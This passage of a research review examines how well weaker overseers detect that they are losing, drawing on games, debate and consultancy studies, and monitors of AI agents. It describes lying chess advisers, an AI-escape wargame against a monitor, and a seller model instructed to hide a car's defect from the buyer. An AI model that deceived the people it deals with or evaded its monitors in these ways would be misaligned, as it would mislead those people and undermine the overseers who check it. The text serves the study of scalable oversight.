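|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% in half, 25% in half | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 400 points apart | 17% in half, 1% in half | 0.082 | 0.076 |

Reading the board improves the Brier score by 0.063 in games between equal players, but by only 0.006 for the underdog in mismatched games. An overseer who ignores the board in mismatched games gets a much better score than one who reads it in equal games. A low Brier score may therefore mean only that the result was easy to guess. A fairer test compares each overseer with someone who knows only the ratings.

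### When is a lead safe?

In some sports, a forecaster needs only the score and the clock. Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, treated the difference between two teams' scores as a random walk, as if a coin toss decided who scored next. For evenly matched teams, the chance that a lead of L points survives the remaining τ seconds without the other team drawing level is:

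chance that the lead is safe = erf(L / √(4Dτ))

Here erf is the error function, a standard curve that rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. D measures how quickly the score difference wanders. In professional basketball, a score is worth 2.07 points on average and comes about every 31 seconds. The team that has just scored gives up the ball, so it scores next only 36 percent of the time, which slows the wandering. These figures give D = 0.0391 squared points per second.

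A ten-point lead with 7.87 minutes left is 90 percent safe by this formula. "Safe" is stricter than "winning", because a team can lose its lead and still win. Between equal teams, each side has an even chance once the scores are level, so a 90 percent safe lead means a 95 percent chance of winning. The same reasoning gives the deficit at which a team's chance of winning falls to the threshold of 0.25 from the invented 60-move game:

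| Time left | Deficit at a 25% chance of winning | Deficit at a 5% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 7.2 points | 17.5 points |
| 12 minutes | 5.1 points | 12.3 points |
| 7.87 minutes | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 2 minutes | 2.1 points | 5.0 points |

A team that stays five points behind from half-time crosses the 0.25 threshold with about 12 minutes left. An overseer who watches only the size of the deficit would miss this, just as they would miss how much a small lead matters late in a game of Go.

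The formula closely matched data from 11,744 professional basketball games, overstating the safety of a lead by at most 6.2 percent. It was also accurate for ice hockey. In college football, small leads were much safer than predicted, possibly because the teams are often badly mismatched. Clauset and colleagues extended the formula to unequal teams. If one team is expected to outscore the other by 13 points over a whole game, the ten-point lead above is about 95 percent safe when the stronger team holds it and 83 percent safe when the weaker team does. Players who start a game against Leela with an extra rook are in the weaker team's position, so their lead is less safe than it would be against an equal opponent.

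The random walk also limits how early anyone can predict the result. In this model, the last moment at which the scores are level between equal teams is most likely to fall near the start or the end of the game, and it falls in the final tenth about 20 percent of the time. Even a perfect forecaster can't predict those results early, because they depend on what happens late in the game. So a late warning counts against an overseer only if the evidence was available earlier.

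Basketball overseers have the advantage of a scoreboard that both sides accept. In Go or chess, overseers spend most of their effort working out who is ahead.

### Coherent forecasts can still be late

A forecaster's estimates can also be checked against each other, without knowing the right answer at any point. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a rational person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be learning something. They measure movement by squaring each change in the estimate and adding up the squares. They measure the uncertainty in an estimate p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. For a rational forecaster:

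expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

The proof is one line of algebra. If the estimate goes from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's next estimate equals the current one on average, because the current estimate should already include any predictable change. So p − q averages zero, and therefore the whole expression does too.

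Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads. The estimate starts at 25 percent, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50 percent and then goes to zero or 100 percent, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

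An overseer who notices nothing until the last move can pass this test. If the overseer puts the player's chance of winning at 50 percent until then, and at 0 after seeing the loss, the movement is 0.5² = 0.25, which exactly matches the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 to 0. A more alert overseer might correctly change the estimate to either 25 or 75 percent halfway through. After a drop to 25 percent, the player loses three times out of four, for a total movement of 0.125, and wins once in four, for a total of 0.625. The average is again 0.25. The test can't distinguish these two overseers, although only the second gives any warning before the last move, and does so halfway through the game.

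An overseer who says 50 percent until the last move would pass even after losing every game, because any change that starts from exactly 50 percent satisfies the equation. A calibration check would catch this overseer, since half the games should have been wins, but it would miss one who gives the same estimates and wins half the time. To detect that an overseer recognizes a loss too late, its estimates during the game have to be compared with those of a better judge.

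The test is much better at detecting misplaced confidence. In KataGo's typical losses to the attacking program, its estimated chance of winning falls from 99 percent to zero. That fall produces a movement of 0.98, while the initial uncertainty is only 0.0099. A rational forecaster's estimate would fall this way once in a hundred games, but KataGo's did so in most of its games against the attacking program.

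Overseers who change their forecasts too much are easier to detect than those who change them too little. If an overseer starts at 50 percent and the movement in a single game exceeds 2.69, Augenblick and Rabin can reject rational updating with 95 percent confidence. They can't reject it because a forecast barely moved in a single game, since the overseer may have received no useful evidence.

The researchers applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, movement in the forecasts exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20 percent, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others. An algorithm's estimates of win probabilities during baseball games moved slightly too little. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal once the researchers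 had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. When a position gets worse by one percentage point per move, each move is weak evidence, so an overseer who sees the decline may raise too many false alarms and then respond too little when something decisive happens. But people can overreact only to evidence they notice, and the small errors in the Leela odds games were often hard to notice.

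### Luck and hidden information

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position. When part of it is hidden, a losing player can also attribute the losing to bad luck.

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A player learns an enemy piece's rank only when it fights one of their own. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4.

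The researchers chose a long series partly because good Stratego players have to randomise, so weaker players beat stronger ones more often than in chess. They also wanted to give Niemeijer time to find the program's weaknesses, and told him that it would not adapt to him. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would have been about 0.00026. A single win would have been almost no evidence that one was stronger, and even five wins in a row would happen about 3 percent of the time between equals.

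Players who faced Ataraxos said that it "feels preternaturally lucky", because it always seemed to have the right pieces in the right places. They also found its pieces unusually hard to identify from their moves, and thought some of its gambles were arrogant. An opponent who plans well under uncertainty will look lucky to anyone who can't see the planning. That impression might be correct in any one game, and it gives the losing player a reason to wait for the luck to change.

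Hidden information also complicates the definition of a turning point. A reference evaluator that can see every piece might mark a position as lost because an attacker is two moves from an undefended flag. A player who can't identify the attacker may be right to think the game is level. The detection lag measured against that evaluator therefore includes both the player's misjudgments and facts the player couldn't have known. A fairer evaluator would use only the information available to the player. Sokota and colleagues chart the program's estimate of its chances through all 20 games, but they give no matching estimates from Niemeijer, so the series doesn't show when he realised he was losing.

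A smaller advantage takes many more games to detect. The researchers also tested Ataraxos on Barrage Stratego, a riskier variant with eight pieces a side. Without lookahead, it beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. An equally strong player would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time, so 50 games were not enough to show which side was better. With lookahead, the program won a second series by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. An equally strong player would do that well only about 1 percent of the time.

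Poker needs far larger samples. In 2015 four professionals finished ahead of the program Claudico, but a commenter on Good Judgment Open who had watched the match recalled that the margin was not statistically significant. In January 2017 its successor Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over 20 days. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt one professional the same cards that Libratus held against another. Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), with a p-value of 0.0002.

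That advantage is enormous by professional standards but almost impossible to see in any one hand, where a player can win or lose 200 big blinds. Statistical certainty grows with the square root of the number of hands. The final result implies that the professionals would have needed roughly 30,000 hands to rule out bad luck at the usual 5 percent level. At 6,000 hands a day, they would have been losing for about five days before they could tell from the score alone.

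## Do advisers and debates help a weaker judge?

The poker professionals who lost to Libratus could judge how they were doing only by the score. An overseer may also be able to ask someone stronger, but that helps only if the overseer can tell good advice from bad.

### Chess advisers that may be lying

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to study this problem. A player faces an opponent of equal strength and gets advice from an AI that plays far better than the player does. The AI is called an "oracle" because it can only send and receive messages. It is randomly assigned to help the player win or to make the player lose, and the player knows the odds of each but not which was chosen. A lying oracle is likely enough that always following the advice is worse than always ignoring it, so the player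 can gain only by judging the oracle's recommendations.

A lying oracle has to steer the game towards positions where a bad move looks good and fails only several moves later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended obvious blunders. An honest oracle also has trouble being believed, since the strongest move may look strange to a weaker player and a liar can say anything an honest adviser can. Miller and colleagues wanted to know how unlikely honesty must be before the player should ignore the oracle. A cutoff of 40 percent would be worse than one of 20 percent, because the player would already need fairly high trust in the oracle for its advice to be useful.

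Miller and colleagues also suggested tracking the player's own estimate of winning throughout the game, because an experimenter who sees only that the player took the advice can't tell desperation from trust. A player in a hopeless position may follow a probable liar because they are likely to lose anyway. In their example, a prize is behind one of N doors. A player who guesses wins with probability 1/N, while one who follows the oracle wins whenever the oracle is friendly. With ten doors, guessing wins only 10 percent of the time, so it is worth following an oracle that has a 15 percent chance of being friendly. The estimates would also show when players realised they were losing, although that was not why Miller and colleagues proposed them.

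### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023 members of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, tried a version of this with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. A player called Alex faced the chess program Komodo 12 and discussed each move with three stronger players in a group chat. Zane was the honest adviser, and the other two secretly wanted Alex to lose. Zane very roughly estimated Alex's rating at 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, the advisers' at 1500 to 1600, and the program's at 1200 to 1300.

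Alex won. At the end, he gave a 70 percent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

That liar, who used the name aphyer, had planned to build trust with good advice and betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that he ran out of time. On move 21 he tried to talk Alex out of what looked like the best move by inventing a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped. The queen really could have been trapped, so the lie probably saved Alex from a serious mistake that Zane had recommended, and it made Alex trust aphyer more. Later Zane recommended a good pawn sacrifice, but everyone found it too suspicious to play.

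The record contains only hints of when Alex began to suspect the other liar, Adam Yedidia. Yedidia thought afterwards that he might have given himself away on move 7 by suggesting a move that an engine rates about as highly as the one Alex chose. On move 17 he proposed a pawn push that was White's first big mistake, and Alex noted who had recommended it. But Zane forgot to tell the players in advance that Alex would have to guess who was lying, and Alex gave probabilities only at the end.

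Alex concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move would improve his position than to find a good move himself. This supports the idea that checking is easier than playing, at least across a modest gap in skill. He also avoided risky positions, even when the advisers strongly recommended them.

The second game had the opposite result. A beginner played a weaker version of Komodo with three advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com, two of whom were liars. On move 22 one of the liars urged him to capture a rook, and the honest adviser called it a horrible blunder. The group was running out of time, so the beginner took the rook at once and lost his queen. Afterwards he said he was sure that the adviser who had urged the capture had been lying. He hadn't understood that there were two liars, but once told, he identified the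 second with 90 percent confidence.

One player won while trusting a liar, and the beginner lost even though he could name both liars. It is unclear whether he was sure before he captured the rook, and so recognised the liar in time but followed the advice anyway, or worked it out only from losing his queen, when it was too late.

Two games can't show how often lying advisers succeed. The second player was also much weaker than his advisers, short of time, and confused about chess notation, and any of these could explain the loss. Readers disagreed about whether the confusion spoiled the test. One argued that people supervising AI will be confused too, and that good advisers should prevent such errors. Another thought that when the skill gap is large, advisers have to rely on general principles, which a liar can quote just as easily. Alex also survived the first bad advice and could learn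 from who had given it, a chance many overseers would not have.

### One position, two advisers

Judging a single position takes less time than playing a whole game, and the player has no earlier advice to learn from. *AI debate* (2023), another LessWrong post, invited readers to question two imaginary AIs about one move. The organiser wrote both AIs' answers. The honest AI recommended a move that an engine scores at about +2 pawns, and the liar recommended one that it scores at about −2. On the Lichess curve, those scores correspond to a 68 percent and a 32 percent chance of winning.

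One reader, who estimated their rating at around 1450 on Chess.com, asked both advisers about several lines and bluffed about ignoring them, but still gave the liar a 75 percent chance of being honest and chose the move it recommended. After checking the position with Stockfish, the reader saw no realistic way to have caught the lie, since it still wasn't clear six moves later why White was losing. The organiser was more optimistic, because the reader had never asked the honest adviser about the pawn capture that refuted the move. But deciding which capture to ask about takes some of the skill that the reader lacked.

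In a second position, readers saw a written debate and could not ask questions. The same reader at first leaned towards the better move, then lost confidence when its advocate defended it with a line too long to follow. Two stronger players, one of them rated 2100, also preferred the other move. The organiser conceded that there was little difference between the two moves.

### When one tip matters

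Even honest advice has to reach a player at the right moment. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, played two equally weak copies of Stockfish against each other and let a full-strength copy choose a few of White's moves. Without help, White's average score was 0.51.

| Tips allowed | Score with tips at random moments | Score when the adviser chose the moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 |
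| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 |

A single well-timed tip helped more than five tips at random moments, which raised the score only to 0.585. To time its tips, the adviser simulated the moves that White would probably play and compared them with its own. When it had only one tip to give, it gave it when the adviser's moves would raise White's expected score by at least 0.205 more than White's own moves would.

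A weak player can't use this rule, because it requires knowing the better move. Overseers would therefore benefit from an adviser that can interrupt them, as well as one they can call when they think something is wrong. Keren didn't test dishonest tips, but if one good move at the right moment raises the expected score by 15 points, one bad move could plausibly lower it by about as much, so a dishonest adviser may need to mislead the player only once. The exact figures may not apply to people, because a weakened Stockfish makes partly random mistakes and is easier to simulate than a person.

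### Debate and consultancy

AI safety researchers have studied advice mostly through questions that have a right answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling it convincingly. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for testing whether a debate adds anything.

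*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a text. Michael and colleagues then found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the text and the human judge could not. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same advantage when stronger models debated and weaker models judged, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

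Consultancy also did badly partly because of how researchers set it up. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that consultants in these experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, and that many of the human judges' errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

So part of debate's early success came from showing judges facts they had no other way to see. This helps when an AI agent has read files that its overseer hasn't. But in chess and Go, the weaker player can already see the whole board and struggles to understand what the position means.

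### People improved after debate, from a low start

In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested debates on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and answered again. Across five experiments, 507 people took part.

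| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, vote weighted by confidence after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Accuracy among people who read a debate rose from 41 to 57.6 percent, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028). These percentages fit a group of 92, of whom 38 were right before reading and 53 after. However, accuracy would have risen to about 50 percent if people had guessed again at random after reading, so guessing could explain up to nine of the 16 points. The final score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so 50 percent is within its range. The consultancy group started near 50 percent, so guessing again would not have raised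 its score.

More encouragingly, judges were right more often when they were confident. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61 percent of all answers were correct, compared with 75 percent of those given with a confidence of at least 85. An overseer could act on confident judgements and pass the rest to someone stronger, though only 28 percent of answers were that confident. Group votes were also more accurate than individual answers, but discussing the question after reading the debate added almost nothing.

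GPT-5.2 improved significantly, but most of the other AI judges did not. Many of them already knew the answers, so they had less room to improve than the people did. For this reason, Carro and colleagues also gave some models a false general belief about the subject. Debate then corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistaken beliefs, and its share of correct answers rose from 4 to 20 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 held on to its mistaken beliefs more firmly after the debate, and its share fell from 13 to 8 percent.

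Adding more AI judges didn't fix this. In panels of three copies of Claude, outvoted judges often changed their answers, and judges with the correct answer gave way more often than judges with the wrong one (26 percent against 18 percent). In panels of different models, judges with the wrong answer gave way more often. An overseer who asks several copies of the same model for a second opinion may therefore get agreement without extra accuracy.

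### A critic that catches wrong answers

Developers can also use debate to produce reward labels, the judgements of right and wrong used to train a model. If the judge approves a wrong answer, the model learns to produce more like it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker model label answers. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. The consultancy version had no critic.

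The labels were scored with macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points, though one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, the critic had almost no effect.

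The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had the criticism, which it treated as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but anyone planning to use a critic can test for both conditions beforehand.

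In the three successful pairings, judges with a critic approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected correct answers about as often as they did without one. This matters for early warning because the critic reduced missed problems without causing more false alarms. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

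### Letting the advisers settle it

A weak judge may be unable to follow an argument between experts. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the experts try to agree. They used 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The models had up to five turns to look for the crux, the specific point that caused their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

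| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two experts arguing separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The method helped the weakest judges most. In one set of comparisons, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points for the stronger ones. The stronger judges could apparently learn from the conflict in a debate.

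But the weak judges rarely decided anything themselves. The experts reached agreement on at least 96 percent of questions, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of the 607 such cases that Jiang and colleagues report. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the experts. The better expert in each pair was right 64.6 percent of the time before any discussion, so a judge who knew which expert was better and always copied its initial answer would have done slightly better than disagreement resolution. Picking one of the two answers at random would have scored 50 percent, about the same as debate.

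Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, but most of the judge's mistakes still came after both experts had agreed on a wrong answer. The method removes disagreement between advisers, which is one of the few warning signs a weak overseer can see without understanding the subject.

Zhang and colleagues set out a stricter alternative, in which the judge accepts a claim only after it passes a series of small checks. The method requires knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim, however clever the adviser's answers are. For example, a judge can test a claimed product of two large matrices by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time, and passes five tests at most about 3 percent of the time. But a judge who makes a mistake in 2 percent of checks will also reject a correct product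 nearly 10 percent of the time over five checks, so extra checks reduce missed errors but add false alarms. Nobody has a similar test for whether a middlegame position in chess is lost.

### Mafia, wargames and chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues wanted to predict how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They rated each model separately as a Guard (the overseer) and as a Houdini, then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by people's votes between chatbots. In their framework, ratings are flat among models too weak to understand a game, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once more ability no longer helps, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw.

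In their version of Mafia, five villagers are the Guards and one secret Mafia member is the Houdini. The Mafia member removes a villager each night. Each day the survivors discuss their suspicions in three rounds, then vote on whom to remove. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member and lose if only one villager is left with the Mafia member. If every vote removes someone, the villagers get only two votes, so a villager who identifies the Mafia member after the second wrong vote is too late.

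The wargame takes place at a fictional AI company over five simulated months. Each month, an AI trying to escape and a monitor trying to stop it each submit five actions to a narrator, the model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The narrator combines the actions into a story and tells each side what it would have seen. After the fifth month, the narrator decides whether the AI has escaped.

The two games also produced different trends. In Mafia, greater general ability improved the villagers' play more than the Mafia member's. In the wargame, more capable monitors did better, but more capable AIs were no better at escaping. The narrator's habits may have influenced this result. In 12 percent of the transcripts, the AI was trying to manipulate the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma.

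Engels and colleagues then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the strongest model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, but the game favours overseers so much that the two are evenly matched in it. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, overseeing the strongest model directly succeeds 50 percent of the time. With one intermediate model, each stage succeeds 76 percent of the time and the whole chain succeeds 58 percent of the time. With two, each stage succeeds 82 percent of the time, but the whole chain succeeds only 56 percent of the time.

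A chain of intermediate models helps only if the game favours overseers. If the game favours neither side, direct oversight across a 400-point gap succeeds 9 percent of the time, and adding one intermediate model lowers this to 6 percent.

The estimates for a 400-point gap range from 51.7 percent for debate to 9.4 percent for the wargame, using the best number of stages for each game. Debate has the highest estimate mainly because its judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing. The wargame's low figure probably has little to do with the 400-point gap, since stronger AIs were no better at escaping than weaker ones. The estimates also assume that a model that passes one stage can be trusted to oversee the next, but winning a game of Mafia doesn't show that a model is trustworthy.

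### A buyer who is warned and still buys

Advice can also fail to help even when it arrives in time. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had AI models negotiate over a used car. The seller asked for $12,600 and knew the transmission would soon need a repair costing about $6,000. The researchers told the seller to hide the fault. The buyer knew only the mileage and the usual market value of $10,990 to $12,540. The needed repair reduced the car's value to roughly $5,000 to $6,500.

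In some trials, a small third model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer before its next turn whenever the seller seemed to be concealing something. When a mid-sized buyer faced a much larger seller, the warnings raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from about 8 to 41 percent, and to 56 percent when the seller was told about the monitor. With 100 trials per condition, the first increase is far too large to be chance, but the second is less certain.

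The monitor helped the smallest buyer less. Against the same large seller, this buyer accepted a deal more than half the time despite the monitor's warnings. Prices in the monitored deals were lower, but many were still well above the car's value.

The buyer could walk away until agreeing, so any warning before the deal came before the outcome was decided. In these cases, the weaker side lost because it didn't act on what it had been told, like the chess beginner who ignored the honest adviser and took the rook. A measure of early warning should therefore record whether the overseer acted on the warning.

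The monitor could read the seller's private reasoning and knew what the seller was hiding, two advantages that an overseer may not have. When Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of its warnings by hand, 50 were correct. They didn't check how many lies it missed.

### What the experiments recorded

To measure detection lag, an experimenter needs the overseer's estimates during the task. Almost none of these experiments collected them.

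| Experiment | What the judge or player stated | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Deception Chess* | Who was lying, with a probability | At the end |
| *AI debate* | Which adviser was honest, with a probability | At the end |
| Carro and colleagues | An answer and a confidence | Before and after the debate |
| Elasky and colleagues | Whether an answer was correct | At the end |
| Jiang and colleagues | An answer | At the end |
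| Engels and colleagues | No estimate used in the analysis, only who won | At the end |
| Coffey and colleagues | Messages and offers, with no reported estimate of the car's value | Every turn |

Jiang and colleagues recorded how confident the experts were as they discussed each question, which shows when these advisers changed their minds, but they didn't record how confident the judge was.

Carro and colleagues came closest, and their design would need only two more questions per debate, asking for the judge's estimate after the first and second turns. Suppose a judge gives the true statement a 60 percent chance before the debate, 30 percent after the first turn, 45 percent after the second and 60 percent after the third. The existing record would show no change. The two extra answers would show that the first turn misled the judge, who needed two more turns to recover. If most judges recovered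 in this way, short debates would be dangerous. If most had settled on an answer after the first turn, the later turns would waste the judge's time, as they did for the AI judges that Elasky and colleagues tested.

But a judge who changes their mind about supersonic aircraft is correcting a mistaken belief, not noticing that things have got worse. The true answer is the same before and after the debate, so even a complete record of it wouldn't show how quickly people notice a loss. To measure that, experimenters need a task in which the overseer's chances change along the way.

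These existing games could test whether weaker overseers can tell they are losing before the outcome is decided. In Mafia, each villager could name the most likely suspect, with a probability, after every round of discussion, giving three estimates before each vote. In the wargame, the monitor could estimate the chance of an escape each month, and the experimenters could replay the rest of the game many times from that month to see how often the AI escaped. In Deception Chess, the player could estimate the chance of winning and the chance that each adviser is honest before each move. Experimenters could check the first estimate against Stockfish's evaluation and the second against the secretly assigned roles. Both estimates are needed because a player can judge the moves well and the advisers badly, as Alex did.

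Asking for estimates may also change them. A player who has to state their chance of winning on every move will probably think about it more than usual, and someone who has just written down 70 percent may be reluctant to write 40. Experimenters could check this by asking half the players on every move and the other half only once, at a random move.

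## How early can a monitor tell that an AI agent is failing?

Experiments with debates and advisers rarely record what the judge believes partway through. Researchers who build AI agents have a practical reason to predict failure early, because an agent that is going to fail costs money at every step and may do damage before it finishes. They use monitors, which read what an agent has done so far and estimate the risk that it will fail. A monitor may be another language model, a small trained classifier, or the agent itself, reporting how confident it is.

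In 2026, several groups measured how early monitors can tell that an AI agent is failing. Their answers range from the first step of a task to the last, in large part because the monitors had to predict different things.

### Scoring a monitor on half a trajectory

The usual score for a monitor is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a monitor gives two failed runs risks of 0.7 and 0.4, and three successful runs risks of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the failed run has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

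To test how early a monitor can detect failure, researchers cut every trajectory at the same fraction of its length and show the monitor only the part before the cut. They then compare its scores with how the runs ended. Repeating this at 10 percent, 20 percent and so on gives a curve of AUROC against progress. During a live run, nobody can tell which point on the curve applies, because the run's final length is still unknown and step 15 is the halfway point only if the run stops at step 30.

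AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so someone still has to choose an alarm threshold that works. For example, a monitor that gives every successful run a risk of 0.90 and every failed run 0.91 has a perfect AUROC, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would stop every run.

A monitor can also score well without reading the run. Suppose half the tasks are hard, and agents succeed at 90 percent of the easy tasks and 10 percent of the hard ones. A monitor that only labels each task easy or hard gets an AUROC of 0.90, but it can't distinguish a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

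In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a simple classifier for each task on earlier attempts at it. These classifiers predicted the outcomes of further attempts at the same task with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The researchers also built a model that needs only a few examples of a new task, and report that it makes confident predictions long before a run ends. Using it to stop unpromising runs during training reduced computation by up to 47 percent.

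### The agent's own confidence

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested whether agents can predict their own failures. Five models, with between 27 billion and a trillion parameters, answered 646 questions from three research benchmarks. Two require persistent web searching, in English and in Chinese, and the third consists of expert-level exam questions. Each model tried each question eight times, with up to 80 searches or page visits per attempt, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers also used the probabilities each model assigned to each word to calculate how uncertain it was about its wording.

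At the final step, stated confidence predicted failure with a mean AUROC of 0.85. At the halfway point no signal passed 0.60, and at 90 percent of the way through every signal was still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than confidence alone.

These scores lead to many false alarms. Suppose an overseer stops every run whose confidence is below 80 at the halfway point. Going by the study's averages, about 62 of every 100 runs would fail and 38 would succeed. The rule would stop 38 of the failing runs and 18 of the successful ones. At the final step, the same rule would catch only 28 or 29 failures but wrongly flag just one or two successes.

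Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, this produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent to reconsider whenever its confidence fell. The advice suits web research, where a failed run leaves nothing to undo. But if an agent can delete files, a warning at the last step may come long after it has done irreversible damage.

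### Path switching

The researchers attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which agents abandon one line of search and start another, as they often do. In their example, an agent has to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searches for headmasters who became ambassadors, and its confidence is 70 percent, then 65. It switches to headmasters whose students won Nobel prizes, at 60 percent, and then combines the two clues, at 55 percent. On the next step it finds the right man, and its confidence rises to 85 percent. An alarm that stopped the run when confidence fell below 60 percent would have ended it one step before the agent found him.

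A search for phrases like "let me try a different approach" found at least one switch of approach in 87 percent of runs on the English web-search benchmark, with an average of 8.5 per run, and in 37 percent of runs on the exam questions. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch, but had reached 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. When the researchers grouped one model's questions by difficulty, confidence became more informative after the last switch in every group.

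An overseer can't make much use of this improvement, because nobody knows which switch is the last until the run is over. The steps after the last switch are also the closest to the end, so part of the improvement may come from the run being nearly finished.

The wording of the question probably matters too. In the main experiment, the agents rated how likely their next action was to turn up relevant information. In two alternative versions, tested on one model, the question was whether continuing on the current path would lead to the correct answer. An agent that is about to change course can give a low answer and still expect to succeed. The agents did not rate the whole attempt's chance of success in any of the three versions, so they may have known a little more than their answers showed.

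Path switching should matter less when an agent's actions have lasting effects, since a bad file edit still constrains the agent after it switches paths. Li and colleagues tested this on command-line tasks, where only half the runs contained a switch. They also had a newer model, GLM-5.1, monitor GLM-4.7's web searches from outside for patterns such as repeated failed searches. All AUROC figures below are for GLM-4.7's runs.

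| Progress | Web research, agent's own confidence | Web research, outside monitor | Command-line tasks, agent's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.717 |
| 70% | 0.584 | 0.727 | 0.716 |
| 100% | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.789 |

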